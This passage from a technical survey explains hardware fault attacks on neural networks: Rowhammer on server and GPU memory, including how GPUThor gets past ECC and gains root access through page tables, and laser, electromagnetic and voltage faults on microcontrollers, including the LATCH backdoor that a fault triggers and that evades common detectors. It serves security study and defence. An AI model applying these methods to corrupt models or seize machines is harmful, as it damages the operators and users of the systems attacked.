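Fine-tuning changes the weights but not which numbers the software keeps at high precision. Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned the six image and speech models for 50 passes over the data and simulated up to four flips at the start of each pass. Four of the models became no more accurate than random guessing in every run. Training partly repaired the two larger ResNets between flips, and accuracy fell to that level in 92% of runs on ResNet-18 and 44% on ResNet-50. Even so, ResNet-50's average accuracy fell from 96.1% to 24.6%.

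Storing the weights in fewer bits didn't help either. With 4-bit or 6-bit weights, the attack succeeded in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs on the three models tested, because the biases and normalisation weights stayed as they were.

Range restriction limits each layer's output to the values it normally takes. In 2019, Hong and colleagues used it to cut the share of vulnerable weights in a floating-point AlexNet from 47% to 5% with no loss of accuracy. Ranger, a version of this defense, did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six models. An 8-bit layer already limits its output to nearly the same range. A corrupted bias pushes part of the output to the edge of that range for every input, and the limit keeps it there. Stricter limits on each channel lowered the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5% but left it above 96% on the other five models.

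Aegis, another defence, adds extra classifiers partway through the network and picks one at random to answer each input, so that damage to a late layer affects only some answers. With Aegis in place, the 2019 Bit-Flip Attack can need up to 38 times as many flips. On ResNet-18, however, the median number of flips CoarseHammer needed rose only from 4 to 6, and every run still succeeded. Most of CoarseHammer's targets are in the first few layers, which feed at least eight of the nine classifiers. When the researchers trained the extra classifiers against CoarseHammer's flips, the median rose to 10 and 99% of runs succeeded.

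Many other defences guard only the quantised weights, often just their top bits. Abumandour and colleagues argue that CoarseHammer would evade these defences too. This follows from the design, but they tested the attack only against Ranger and Aegis.

### What CoarseHammer still needs

CoarseHammer ruins a model's accuracy but does not control which wrong answers it gives. Without the weights, the attacker can't predict which wrong answers a flip will cause or keep the other answers correct, and a backdoor requires both. The operator will probably notice the loss of accuracy and restart the service, but the attacker can reuse the same vulnerable pages each time the model loads, so a restart may not help for long while the attacker's program is still running.

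The attacker also has to share the victim's CPU core and copy of Linux while the model loads, so giving each user their own cores should prevent the placement step. Abumandour and colleagues suggest that Linux could also prevent it by reusing freed pages in random order, though this would reduce speed and waste some memory.

Finally, the attack requires vulnerable memory that holds the parameters it targets. Error correction repairs an isolated bit flip in either a weight or a bias. The tests ran models from main memory, but Rowhammer could not reach biases and normalisation weights if an accelerator kept them in on-chip memory.

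## Rowhammer on shared graphics processors

A separate graphics card has its own memory, so bit flips in a server's main memory cannot reach the weights of a model running on the card. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto caused the first Rowhammer flips in the memory of such a card. Their attack, GPUHammer, depended on conditions that an operator could easily avoid. Within about a year, the same team and two other teams found ways around most of those conditions and went from damaging one model to taking over the whole machine.

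The cards in these attacks use GDDR6, a type of DRAM designed for graphics. None of these attacks has worked on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM chips that many data-centre GPUs use instead.

### One flip on a time-shared card

*GPUHammer* assumes an attacker who can run ordinary programs on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory that some clouds also offer. The card's memory error correction (ECC) is off. The victim runs a model on the same card, and scheduling software alternates between the two users, giving each a turn of 250 milliseconds by default. One turn is long enough for hammering, and both users' data can stay in the card's memory between turns.

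The attack works only when users take turns on a whole card, because their data can then end up in neighbouring rows of the same memory bank.

GPU memory is harder to hammer than main memory. Each access takes about four times as long as on a CPU, the memory refreshes its rows more often, and NVIDIA does not disclose how addresses map to rows. The researchers made up for the slow access by running many threads in parallel and worked out the layout from differences in access time. They still found only eight flippable cells in four banks, or about 16 per gigabyte, which is less than a fifth of the lowest rate that Abumandour and colleagues simulated for main memory.

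Even so few cells can ruin a model that stores its weights in 16 bits. Each weight occupies two bytes and starts at an even address, so a given cell always holds the same bit position of whichever weight is stored there. The researchers tried four cells that flip from 0 to 1, and two of them held the top exponent bit. Flipping that bit multiplies a small weight by 65,536. Hong and colleagues had found in simulation that a large share of weights are vulnerable to this flip, so the attacker doesn't need to know the weights.

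To place the victim's model over a useful cell, the researchers relied on RAPIDS, a memory manager common in machine-learning software, which immediately reuses any memory that a program frees. An attacker can therefore free the memory containing that cell just before the victim loads the model. NVIDIA's standard memory manager waits longer before reusing memory, and the researchers did not test the attack on it.

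The table shows what one of the flips did to five image classifiers trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% |
| VGG-16 | 72.2% | 0.08% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.2% | 0.08% |
| Inception-v3 | 69.9% | 0.04% |

The losses range from 56 to 80 percentage points, but they are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model. Each set of 50 took about half an hour. Each attempt moved the model to a different place in memory so that the flip hit a different weight. The first eight attempts removed more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. On someone else's service, the attacker would probably have to wait for the victim to reload the model before each new attempt.

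The other two cells lined up with bits that barely change a weight, so flipping them had almost no effect. None of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so full-precision models were largely unaffected. The researchers did not report a test on 8-bit models, which tolerate random flips much better.

### NVIDIA's first answer

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on ECC. According to the notice, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings".

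Enabling ECC was sound advice against GPUHammer. Each of the eight cells that flipped was in a different row, so no block of data could contain two flips, and ECC repairs a single flip. But ECC is off by default on these cards because it takes up some memory and slows the GPU down, so the advice protected only owners who turned it on.

### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

In spring 2026, three research teams used bit flips in GPU memory to attack page tables instead of weights. A page table records where each page of a program's data is in physical memory. The GPU checks it on every memory access, which keeps one program from accessing another's data. The tables are stored in the card's ordinary memory, so Rowhammer can corrupt them.

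A flip in the address in a page-table entry makes one of the attacker's pages point to the wrong place in physical memory. If the attacker can get another page table placed there, their program can edit that table as if it were its own data and give itself access to any address in GPU memory. Each entry also records whether its page is on the card or in the computer's main memory, so the attacker can try to reach main memory in the same way.

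Whether this second step works depends on the IOMMU, a unit that checks each device's requests for main memory against a list of the pages that device may use. If the IOMMU is off, the GPU can read and write all of main memory. The attacker can then change the operating system's record of which user a program belongs to and gain root access.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues used this method to read and write all of a computer's main memory. The final stage took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials, not counting the earlier search for flippable cells. About 9% of the flips they found were in a usable position. They also tested many more cards than the Toronto team. Of 17 RTX A6000 cards, 16 had flippable cells, averaging 1,032 flips per gigabyte and ranging from 233 to 4,051. None of the eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards had flippable cells.

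GeForge, an attack from another team, also gained root access by corrupting page tables. Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that GeForge caused up to 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

Both GDDRHammer and GeForge needed the IOMMU to be off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes this as the default in a computer's firmware settings, so the assumption is weaker than it may seem.

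*GPUBreach* (2026), from the Toronto group, removed this condition too. Even with the IOMMU on, the GPU has to exchange data with NVIDIA's driver, which runs with full operating-system privileges. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* quotes the researchers as saying they gained root access by combining their control of GPU memory with "newly discovered memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver". All three attacks still required ECC to be off.

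### Why root access changes the threat model

In these attacks, an ordinary user gains root access through a hardware fault and can then overwrite any weight in software.

This removes most of the difficulties of attacking a model through bit flips. The attacker no longer needs a memory cell that is at the right position in a page and flips in the right direction. Extra flips no longer spoil the result, and a backdoor can change as many weights as its designer likes. A program with access to the model's memory could even make the 99 changes to one small layer of the robot model π0.5, which Rowhammer almost certainly could not do.

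An attacker who can read all of GPU memory also does not need to know the weights beforehand, unlike the attacker in DeepHammer or TFL. The attacker can copy the weights from memory, search for the most useful changes on another computer, and then return to make them.

A restart may not undo the damage either, because an attacker with root access can alter the model file on disk as well as the copy in memory. They can also change any program that checks the file's hash or repeatedly hashes the weights in memory. A trustworthy check would have to run somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

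An attacker who controls GPU memory can change a model running on the GPU without root access. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the GPUBreach researchers used this control to reduce a model's accuracy and steal cryptographic keys, as well as to gain root access. The IOMMU protects only the computer's main memory, so turning it on does not protect weights stored on the card.

Measures that make a model tolerate bit flips, such as quantisation, do little against page-table attacks. The operator has to prevent the flips or keep untrusted programs off the card.

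### GPUThor: enough flips to defeat ECC

Until mid-2026, an owner could stop all these attacks by turning on ECC, because bit flips were so rare that two almost never occurred in the same block. In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues) made flips far more common.

To evade TRR, the memory's built-in defence, earlier GPU attacks activated many decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target. Attacks on main memory had long achieved more by activating the neighbouring rows much more often than the decoys. On a GPU this had failed because the card merges repeated requests for the same row into one. Lin and colleagues found a way to keep the requests separate. They also discovered that TRR acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed, which leaves more time for hammering.

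Researchers tested four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation. They hammered four memory banks on each card for 24 hours per bank, with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. They found between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the original GPUHammer experiment. They also ran the GPUHammer attack on the same four cards.

| Card | GPUHammer: flips in four banks | GPUThor: flips in four banks | GPUThor: flips per gigabyte |
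|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 |

The paper's headline figure, a 23,500-fold increase, compares the A5000 with the first GPUHammer result on an A6000. When both attacks ran on the same card, the increase ranged from 143-fold to 2,602-fold. It was smallest on the A5000, which was already by far the easiest card to attack.

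At these rates, GPU memory is about as vulnerable as some main memory. The A5000 had about 44 flippable cells per million bits and the A6000 about 13, compared with 37 on the DDR4 server that Abumandour and colleagues attacked. With ECC off, an attack that needs several chosen flips in a model's weights looks much more practical on these cards than it did in 2025. Lin and colleagues demonstrated crashes and root access, but did not demonstrate an attack on weights.

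With ECC off, attacking the A6000 to gain root access, including the search for flippable cells, took about 22 hours with GPUHammer's method and just over a minute with GPUThor's.

The extra flips matter even more when ECC is on, because the number of blocks with two flips grows with the square of the total number of flips. If n flips fall at random among N blocks, about n² ÷ 2N blocks will contain two flips. A bank of the A6000 holds 128 megabytes, or about 8.4 million blocks of 16 bytes. The formula gives about 12 such blocks per bank for GPUThor's average of 14,311 flips per bank, and practically none for the two flips per bank in the first GPUHammer experiment.

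The measured numbers are close to this estimate, or somewhat above it.

| Card | Double flips expected in four banks | Double flips found | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 266 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 49 | 53 | 0 |

Across the four cards, 387 blocks had two bit flips and two blocks had three. Lin and colleagues counted these with ECC off, so these are flips that ECC would have to handle, not flips it failed to stop.

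### How two or three flips get past the correction

An error-correcting code treats only some patterns of bits as valid. In a standard code that corrects one flipped bit and detects two, any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits. NVIDIA does not publish the code it uses, but Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they caused that each 16-byte block has one byte of check bits.

After one flip, the block differs from the correct pattern by one bit and from every other valid pattern by at least three, so the hardware corrects the error by restoring the nearest valid pattern. After two flips, the block may be equally close to several valid patterns, so the hardware can detect the error but can't correct it.

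Three bit flips can leave a block one bit away from a valid but incorrect pattern. The error-correction hardware then treats the damage as a single flip, changes a fourth bit, and reports a corrected error. The program keeps running with four wrong bits in its data. Lin and colleagues observed this on the A6000.

Two bit flips get past ECC because the GPU responds too slowly. When it detects an error it can't repair, it stops every program on the card, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, during which programs can still read the corrupted data. If the flips are in a page table, the attacker's program can use the altered entry before the GPU stops it.

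The hardware also makes these double errors worse when it tries to repair them, leaving between 2 and 13 wrong bits each time, with an average of about five. This makes the result harder to predict, and only 26 of the 94 double errors that the researchers caused with ECC on could change a page table in a way useful to an attacker.

### Crashes and root access with ECC on

Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on.

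On four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC could not repair and one triple flip that it repaired wrongly. This is about one crash per hour of hammering. They estimate that the A5000 would crash about every 20 minutes. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a lower rate for the A6000, one crash every two hours, but that figure comes from a single bank.

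Each crash ends every program on the card, including other users' programs, and the card is unusable until someone resets it. The average recovery time was 0.3 hours in an earlier study of data-centre GPUs. With that recovery time, an attacker could keep the card out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

The card normally replaces a damaged row with a spare after such an error. While measuring the crash rate, the researchers bypassed this feature, which an ordinary user couldn't do. But each bank has only eight spare rows. One bank had its ninth error within 18 hours, and the card then reported itself as defective. An attacker could therefore make a working card eligible for return to the manufacturer.

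Lin and colleagues also gained root access with ECC on, in two ways. After the triple flip, the attacker's program kept running, so the researchers could then use the GPUBreach method, which worked with the IOMMU on. After a double flip, they had only the 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped, which was too short for the GPUBreach method. But with the IOMMU off, they needed less than a millisecond to change the operating system's record of which user the program ran as. The program kept its root access after the GPU crashed because that record is in main memory.

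Finding suitable cells took about four days, because the attacker had to avoid triggering the errors that make the card replace a row. The final stage took less than two minutes.

| Attack | ECC | IOMMU | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Off | Not relevant | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GDDRHammer | Off | Off | Access to all GPU and main memory |
| GeForge | Off | Off | Root access |
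| GPUBreach | Off | On | Root access |
| GPUThor, double flip | On | Off | Root access, followed by a GPU crash |
| GPUThor, triple flip | On | On | Root access without a crash |

The evidence is much stronger for crashes than for root access with both protections on. The crash rate comes from 94 errors, but the root-access result in the last row of the table depends on one triple flip on one card. The A5000 would probably produce more triple flips, since it had two in the test with ECC off, but the researchers could not check this.

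The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) states that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on. The paper supports this only for the A6000.

Unlike GPUHammer, the attack with ECC on assumes that the attacker runs an unprivileged program on a machine whose GPU nobody else is using, which makes the layout of GPU memory easy to predict. The layout would be less predictable on a busy card with several users, and Lin and colleagues did not demonstrate root access on such a card with ECC on.

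### Who shares a GPU with whom

GPUHammer works only if the attacker and the victim share a card, so its importance depends on how often strangers share one. Software for sharing cards exists, and the paper names NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which can divide a card's time between users, and Google Kubernetes Engine, a service for running groups of containers on Google's cloud.

A Google Kubernetes Engine customer normally runs their own cluster and decides which programs share its GPUs, so the users who take turns on a card are usually colleagues, or clients of the company that runs the cluster, rather than unrelated Google customers. Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor identifies a cloud provider that time-shares one of the vulnerable cards between separate customers. The Next Web describes such sharing as common in cloud AI services but doesn't name a provider.

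*GPUHammer* concludes that two other ways of allocating GPUs stop an attacker from corrupting another customer's data, but leaves testing them to future work. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each user a separate set of memory channels, so two users' data never share a bank. Under NVIDIA's confidential computing, a protected virtual machine has one or more GPUs to itself.

Customers' control over ECC varies by provider. Amazon and Google let customers turn it off from inside their virtual machines, according to *GPUHammer*. The provider from which Lin and colleagues rented their cards had ECC off by default and didn't let customers turn it on, so its customers could not have followed NVIDIA's 2025 advice to enable it. The researchers reported the problem to this provider, which the paper doesn't name.

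Renting a whole card keeps other customers off it but doesn't make the customer's own programs trustworthy. The page-table attacks need only one unprivileged program that can use the GPU. This could be a software package with hidden malicious code, or a job from another user on a university cluster, where many people legitimately run their own GPU programs on the same machines. The operator of such a cluster has more reason to worry about GPUThor than a company that runs only its own software on a dedicated server.

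Taking over a rented virtual machine doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the provider's computer. Lin and colleagues ran all their ECC-enabled experiments on their own workstation, so their results don't show that an attacker could break out of one customer's virtual machine and into another's.

### What NVIDIA advised in August 2026

Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA in April 2026 and also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, summarised the notice for the sites in its network.

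NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer considers it sufficient on its own. It advises owners to use the IOMMU as well, and to check that it is restricting the GPU's access to main memory. It also recommends using data-centre products where security matters most and reviewing which users and programs share a GPU. A driver update alone does not solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory.

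NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to root access. That is consistent with the double-flip attack, which needed the IOMMU off, but less so with the triple-flip attack, which worked with it on but required a rare kind of flip. The GPUBreach method also relied on bugs in NVIDIA's driver. Fixing those bugs could close that route, but the attacker would still control the card's memory and any model in it.

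The notice also recommends that owners watch for corrected and uncorrected memory errors, unexpected GPU resets and replaced rows. Such monitoring could reveal an attack during its preparation, because preparation took days with ECC on and would normally cause many corrected errors. But Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then mostly stops rising. A triple flip also doesn't cause a row replacement, so an operator who watches only for replacements would miss it.

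OSG told its sites to prioritize shared GPUs, GDDR6 cards, and systems on which users can run any program. Its network has included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which use GDDR6, but NVIDIA has not confirmed that either is vulnerable.

The researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web. Working code lowers the skill an attacker needs, and owners of existing cards cannot replace the memory.

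### GPUs with high-bandwidth memory

The confirmed cards are workstation and consumer models. The evidence on data-centre GPUs is more reassuring but also thinner.

GPUHammer reports no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM2e memory. Lin and colleagues tried the much stronger GPUThor attack on an A30, which has HBM2, and also found none. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA also saw no flips on HBM2e with the same hammering patterns. Neither paper reports a test on an H100, which has the newer HBM3.

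Rowhammer can also flip bits in high-bandwidth memory. *GPUHammer* cites earlier laboratory work that did this to HBM2 chips with specialised test equipment, although those chips withstood more activations than the A6000's memory. *GPUHammer* found no flips on the A100, which could be because its memory is more resistant, has a better built-in defence, or repaired the flips before anyone could see them.

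HBM2e and later versions can hide bit flips because they have on-die ECC, which corrects errors inside the memory chip. According to the *GPUHammer* project page, this protection probably hides single flips on the H100, but patterns that cause several flips at once might get past it, as has happened with other kinds of memory. The Phoenix attack, for instance, succeeded on DDR5 memory with on-die ECC.

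Lin and colleagues' GPUThor attack also caused no bit flips on several GPUs without high-bandwidth memory, although most of them use GDDR6 like the vulnerable cards. These were the A10, L4 and L40 data-centre cards, a laptop version of the RTX 3080, the RTX 4090, and Ada-generation workstation cards. The tests covered one gigabyte of memory for each model. Hu and colleagues found flippable cells in 16 of the 17 A6000 cards they studied, so the absence of flips on another model probably reflects a difference in the memory or its defences rather than chance in which card was tested.

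That difference may not last. The A6000 seemed highly resistant in 2025, when researchers found 16 flips per gigabyte. A year later they found more than 100,000 on the same model because they had learned to hammer it more effectively. Nobody has studied the defences in HBM GPUs as closely, so the failure of today's patterns is weak evidence of what a better-designed attack could do.

Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onward would limit some of the damage from bit flips. An uncorrectable error on these models affects only the programs that used the damaged data, so an attacker could not so easily crash other users' work. Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip could still lead to root access, because the error correction has the same basic limit. Their argument applies only if an attacker can first cause three flips in one block, and no published attack has yet caused even one visible flip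 on the A100, although some press reports took the argument as a warning that this GPU is vulnerable.

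## Laser, electromagnetic and voltage faults on devices

Every Rowhammer attack starts with a program running on the victim's machine. Smart cameras, door locks, factory sensors and vehicle control units rarely run outsiders' programs, but an attacker may be able to get hold of the device itself. Many of these devices run a small neural network on a microcontroller, a cheap chip that combines a simple processor with its own memory. Microcontrollers usually lack the DRAM that Rowhammer needs, so attackers disturb the chip from outside.

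### How the equipment disturbs a chip

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. Between ticks, signals travel through the chip's logic, and at the next tick small storage circuits capture whatever values have arrived. A voltage glitch briefly lowers the supply voltage, which slows the signals. A clock glitch makes the next tick come too early. Either way, the storage circuits may capture a wrong value, and the processor may then load a wrong number or skip an instruction.

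To cause an electromagnetic fault, the attacker sends a short high-voltage pulse through a small coil held just above the chip. The changing magnetic field induces currents in the chip's wiring, which can disturb signals or change stored bits. A laser creates a current in the few transistors it shines on, so it can change a single bit. The attacker must first cut open the chip's package so that the light can reach the silicon.

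Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of fault attacks, collected the costs and success rates in this table.

| Method | What it affects | Preparation | Equipment cost | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitch | The whole chip | Connect to the power or clock line | $50 to $600 | 1.4% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | The area under the coil | Get the coil close to the chip | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% |
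| Laser | As little as one bit | Cut open the chip's package | $500 to over $50,000 | Almost 100% |

The success rates come from separate experiments on different chips, so they are only a rough guide. A low rate matters less if the attacker can try again quickly. As Liu and colleagues point out, a fault that works 0.1% of the time succeeds after about a minute at 1,000 attempts per minute, while one that works 1% of the time takes ten minutes at ten attempts per minute.

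Most of the skill goes into finding the right place, moment and strength for the fault. Attackers usually do this on a copy of the device, where crashes don't matter.

### DeepLaser and the first faults in a network

In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) reported the first physical fault attack on a neural network. They opened an 8-bit microcontroller on an Arduino hobbyist board and used a near-infrared laser to make it skip single instructions. The chip was 3 millimetres wide, but only an area of about 50 by 70 micrometres responded. The researchers shifted the laser's timing until they had tried every 62.5-nanosecond instruction in the network's activation functions, which neurons apply to their summed inputs before passing the result on.

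One target was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After handling a positive number, the program normally jumped over the code that set the output to zero. When the laser made the processor skip this jump, the neuron's output became zero regardless of its input. In the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, the laser made the processor skip a minus sign, which changed an output y to 1 − y, so 0.88 became 0.12. Faults in softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities, produced only invalid results or none.

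These physical tests injected one fault at a time into a tiny network with random weights and 12 neurons in its middle layer. *DeepLaser* then simulated the same faults in larger networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. To get a wrong answer more than half the time, an attacker would have to hit at least half the neurons in the last hidden layer if they use sigmoid activation, or three quarters if they use ReLU. For a layer of 80 neurons, that means 40 to 60 well-timed laser shots during one calculation. The physical tests therefore proved that a laser can corrupt a neuron, but they did not prove that it can make a useful network give wrong answers.

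An attacker needs far fewer faults if one instruction affects the whole answer. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 attack by Fukuda and colleagues on the loop in which softmax adds up the classes' scores. A single clock glitch made the program leave the loop after the first class, and the network then put every input in that class. The attacker has to time the glitch well but doesn't need to use a laser or open the chip.

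### Changing a weight only while the chip reads it

Microcontrollers commonly keep a network's weights in flash memory. To read a bit, the chip measures the current through a transistor and compares it with a reference level. A laser aimed at that transistor during the read adds to the current, so a stored 0 reads as a 1. The stored value doesn't change, so the next read without the laser gives a 0.

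Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, tested laser fault injection on plain data in a 32-bit microcontroller. They could choose which of the 32 bits in a word to change by moving the laser along one axis, but they could only turn a 0 into a 1.

Two years later, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, attacked a working network on the same type of processor. The network had 620 parameters, stored as 8-bit integers, and recognised handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. The laser's position determined which bit it changed, and the timing of the shot determined which weight that bit belonged to. Each 32-bit word held four weights, so a laser fixed in one position could reach only a quarter of the network's weights.

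The researchers adapted progressive bit search, the method behind the 2019 Bit-Flip Attack, so that it considered only bits that were 0 and within the laser's reach. The selected bits were the top bits of one column of weights. Setting the top bit turns a small positive weight into a large negative one. Five of these faults lowered accuracy to 39%, and ten lowered it to 25%. Additional faults did not reduce accuracy further. The physical results closely matched the simulation.

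A hash of the stored weights would not reveal this attack, because the flash memory still holds the correct values. But each fault lasts for only one read, so the attacker has to keep the opened chip under the laser and fire again for every answer. Dumont and colleagues present the work as a security evaluation with a worst-case attacker who knows all the weights and can query the model without limit. They also added a signal to the program to trigger the laser. These conditions suit a certification laboratory, or someone studying a device they own, much better than someone tampering with a camera in use.

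### One pulse and four number formats

Electromagnetic pulses are less precise than lasers but need less preparation. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) tested how much the damage from these pulses depends on how a model stores its weights, using four ImageNet classifiers in four formats: 32-bit and 16-bit floating point, and 8-bit and 4-bit integers.

The researchers split each model into pieces of up to 4 megabytes and loaded one piece at a time into a memory chip without error correction. They fired a single 300-volt pulse from a coil 4 millimetres wide, read the damaged weights back, and ran the model with them on an ordinary GPU. They produced 352 damaged models this way.

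One pulse changed about 6% to 7.5% of the bits in the chip, or at least two million bits. The share of changed bits was similar in all four formats, so the differences in accuracy came mainly from how errors affect each format. The table shows accuracy after a pulse hit the piece containing the first, middle or last layers.

| Model and format | Before | First layers hit | Middle layers hit | Last layers hit |
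|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

The ResNets' accuracy fell to near chance in both floating-point formats. In 32-bit models, about 1.3% of the weights in a damaged piece became NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. Other weights grew to around 10³⁸. Integer weights can't become NaN or grow that large because their range is fixed.

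The paper concludes that 8-bit integers offer the best balance of accuracy and resistance, and its abstract highlights VGG-11's accuracy of around 70% after a pulse. That figure applies only when the pulse hits the middle of the network, where one layer takes up about 98 megabytes. The pulse changed roughly 0.6% of that layer's weights, too few to matter. When the pulse hit the first layers, accuracy fell to chance in every format in the table. A model small enough to fit in one such memory chip would also store its first layers there, so 8-bit storage might not protect it.

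The study isolates the effect of the number format but doesn't demonstrate an attack on a complete device. The same three researchers demonstrated one in a separate paper.

### Pulses on a commercial accelerator

Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, attacked a USB stick that runs neural networks for a small computer. They removed the casing and placed a 1-millimetre coil a quarter of a millimetre above the chip. In each trial, they fired one pulse, either one second before or one second after the start of a run through 512 images. The table gives the results of 256 trials for each combination of model and timing.

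| Model | Timing of the pulse | Accuracy collapsed until reload | Device stopped working until restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | While classifying | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | While classifying | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | While classifying | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | While idle | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | While idle | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | While idle | 29% | 12% |

After a collapse, accuracy stayed below 5% until the computer reloaded the model, but the stick kept returning answers without reporting an error. A pulse could cause a collapse even while the stick was idle, after any check made during loading.

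The attacker doesn't need to know the weights or time the pulses precisely, since the researchers' control software could be off by milliseconds. Intel doesn't publish the chip's layout, so the researchers found the sensitive spots by experiment, using about 16,000 pulses. Someone who had done this work on their own stick might need only a few pulses on another. However, the attacker can't choose which wrong answers the model gives, and some pulses freeze the device, which its owner would notice.

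### A backdoor that waits for a fault

Hommes and colleagues used a single fault to make a network give an answer of their choice. Their attack, LATCH, requires the attacker to plant a backdoor in the model before its owner installs it, either by poisoning the training data or by editing the finished weights. The trigger is an unusual value in a feature map (the grid of intermediate results that one layer passes to the next) rather than a pattern in the input image.

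The attacker first buys the same type of board as the victim's and injects faults at different positions and times until one repeatedly changes a single byte in the same way. In the main example, the byte became 127, the largest value a signed 8-bit number can hold. The attacker then builds a backdoor that responds to 127 at that place in the feature map. After the victim installs the model, the attacker injects the same fault while the device is processing an image, and the network gives the answer the attacker chose. The model works normally when no fault is injected, and the fault has no noticeable effect on a model without the backdoor.

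LATCH was tested on ARM Cortex-M4 microcontrollers with small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows how often an attempt produced the intended fault.

| Where the fault strikes | Data | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of the input image | MNIST | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| First layer's feature map | MNIST | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Second layer's feature map | MNIST | 17.8% | 100% |
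| Second layer's feature map | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 100% |

The backdoor worked whenever the fault succeeded. Voltage glitches did surprisingly well for a cheap method that disturbs the whole chip, but the comparison is uneven because they were tested on a different board, designed for fault experiments, with a clock less than a quarter as fast.

In another test, electromagnetic pulses aimed at one multiplication instruction succeeded 13% of the time, and the first success took a median of six attempts. A person trying to fool a face-recognition lock could keep trying. A car passes a road sign only once. Its camera takes many pictures of the sign, but the attacker would need a coil or wire already in place inside the car.

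Four common backdoor detectors did worse when the trigger was in the second layer's feature map than when it was a pixel in the image. With the pixel trigger, all four detected the backdoor on MNIST and three did on CIFAR-10. With the feature-map trigger, one detected it on MNIST and none did on CIFAR-10. Most detectors look for an input pattern that changes the model's answer, and no such pattern exists for the feature-map trigger. One detector did find the backdoor when the fault was injected during its tests, but it then also rejected nearly all the clean images.

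LATCH requires the attacker to have access to the model before delivery and to the device afterwards. The researchers also added signals to the program to mark when each target operation ran. A real attacker would have to infer the timing from the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, which they consider harder but feasible. An attacker who can alter the model could instead plant an ordinary backdoor that responds to a sticker. The fault trigger's main advantage over such a backdoor is better concealment, but it requires access to the chip.

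The researchers also tested a defence that does the same operation twice, disguised by different random numbers each time, and compares the results. In 500 pulses against the protected copying step, no fault got through. Two faults in quick succession could defeat the check, but their equipment could not fire fast enough. Protecting the multiplication instruction this way takes ten instructions instead of one.

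### Why not just replace the software?

An attacker with physical access to a device can often do more harm by simpler means than fault injection, such as breaking a camera or cutting its power instead of lowering its accuracy. If the device accepts any software, the attacker can also install their own model and control every output. Injecting a fault is worthwhile only if replacing the model is difficult or unattractive.

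A device with secure boot checks a digital signature before it starts any software, so it will refuse an altered model if the signature covers the weights. Manufacturers can also lock a microcontroller's memory to stop people reading or rewriting it through the programming port. A fault injected during normal operation avoids both protections, because the device is still running the approved program with the approved weights.

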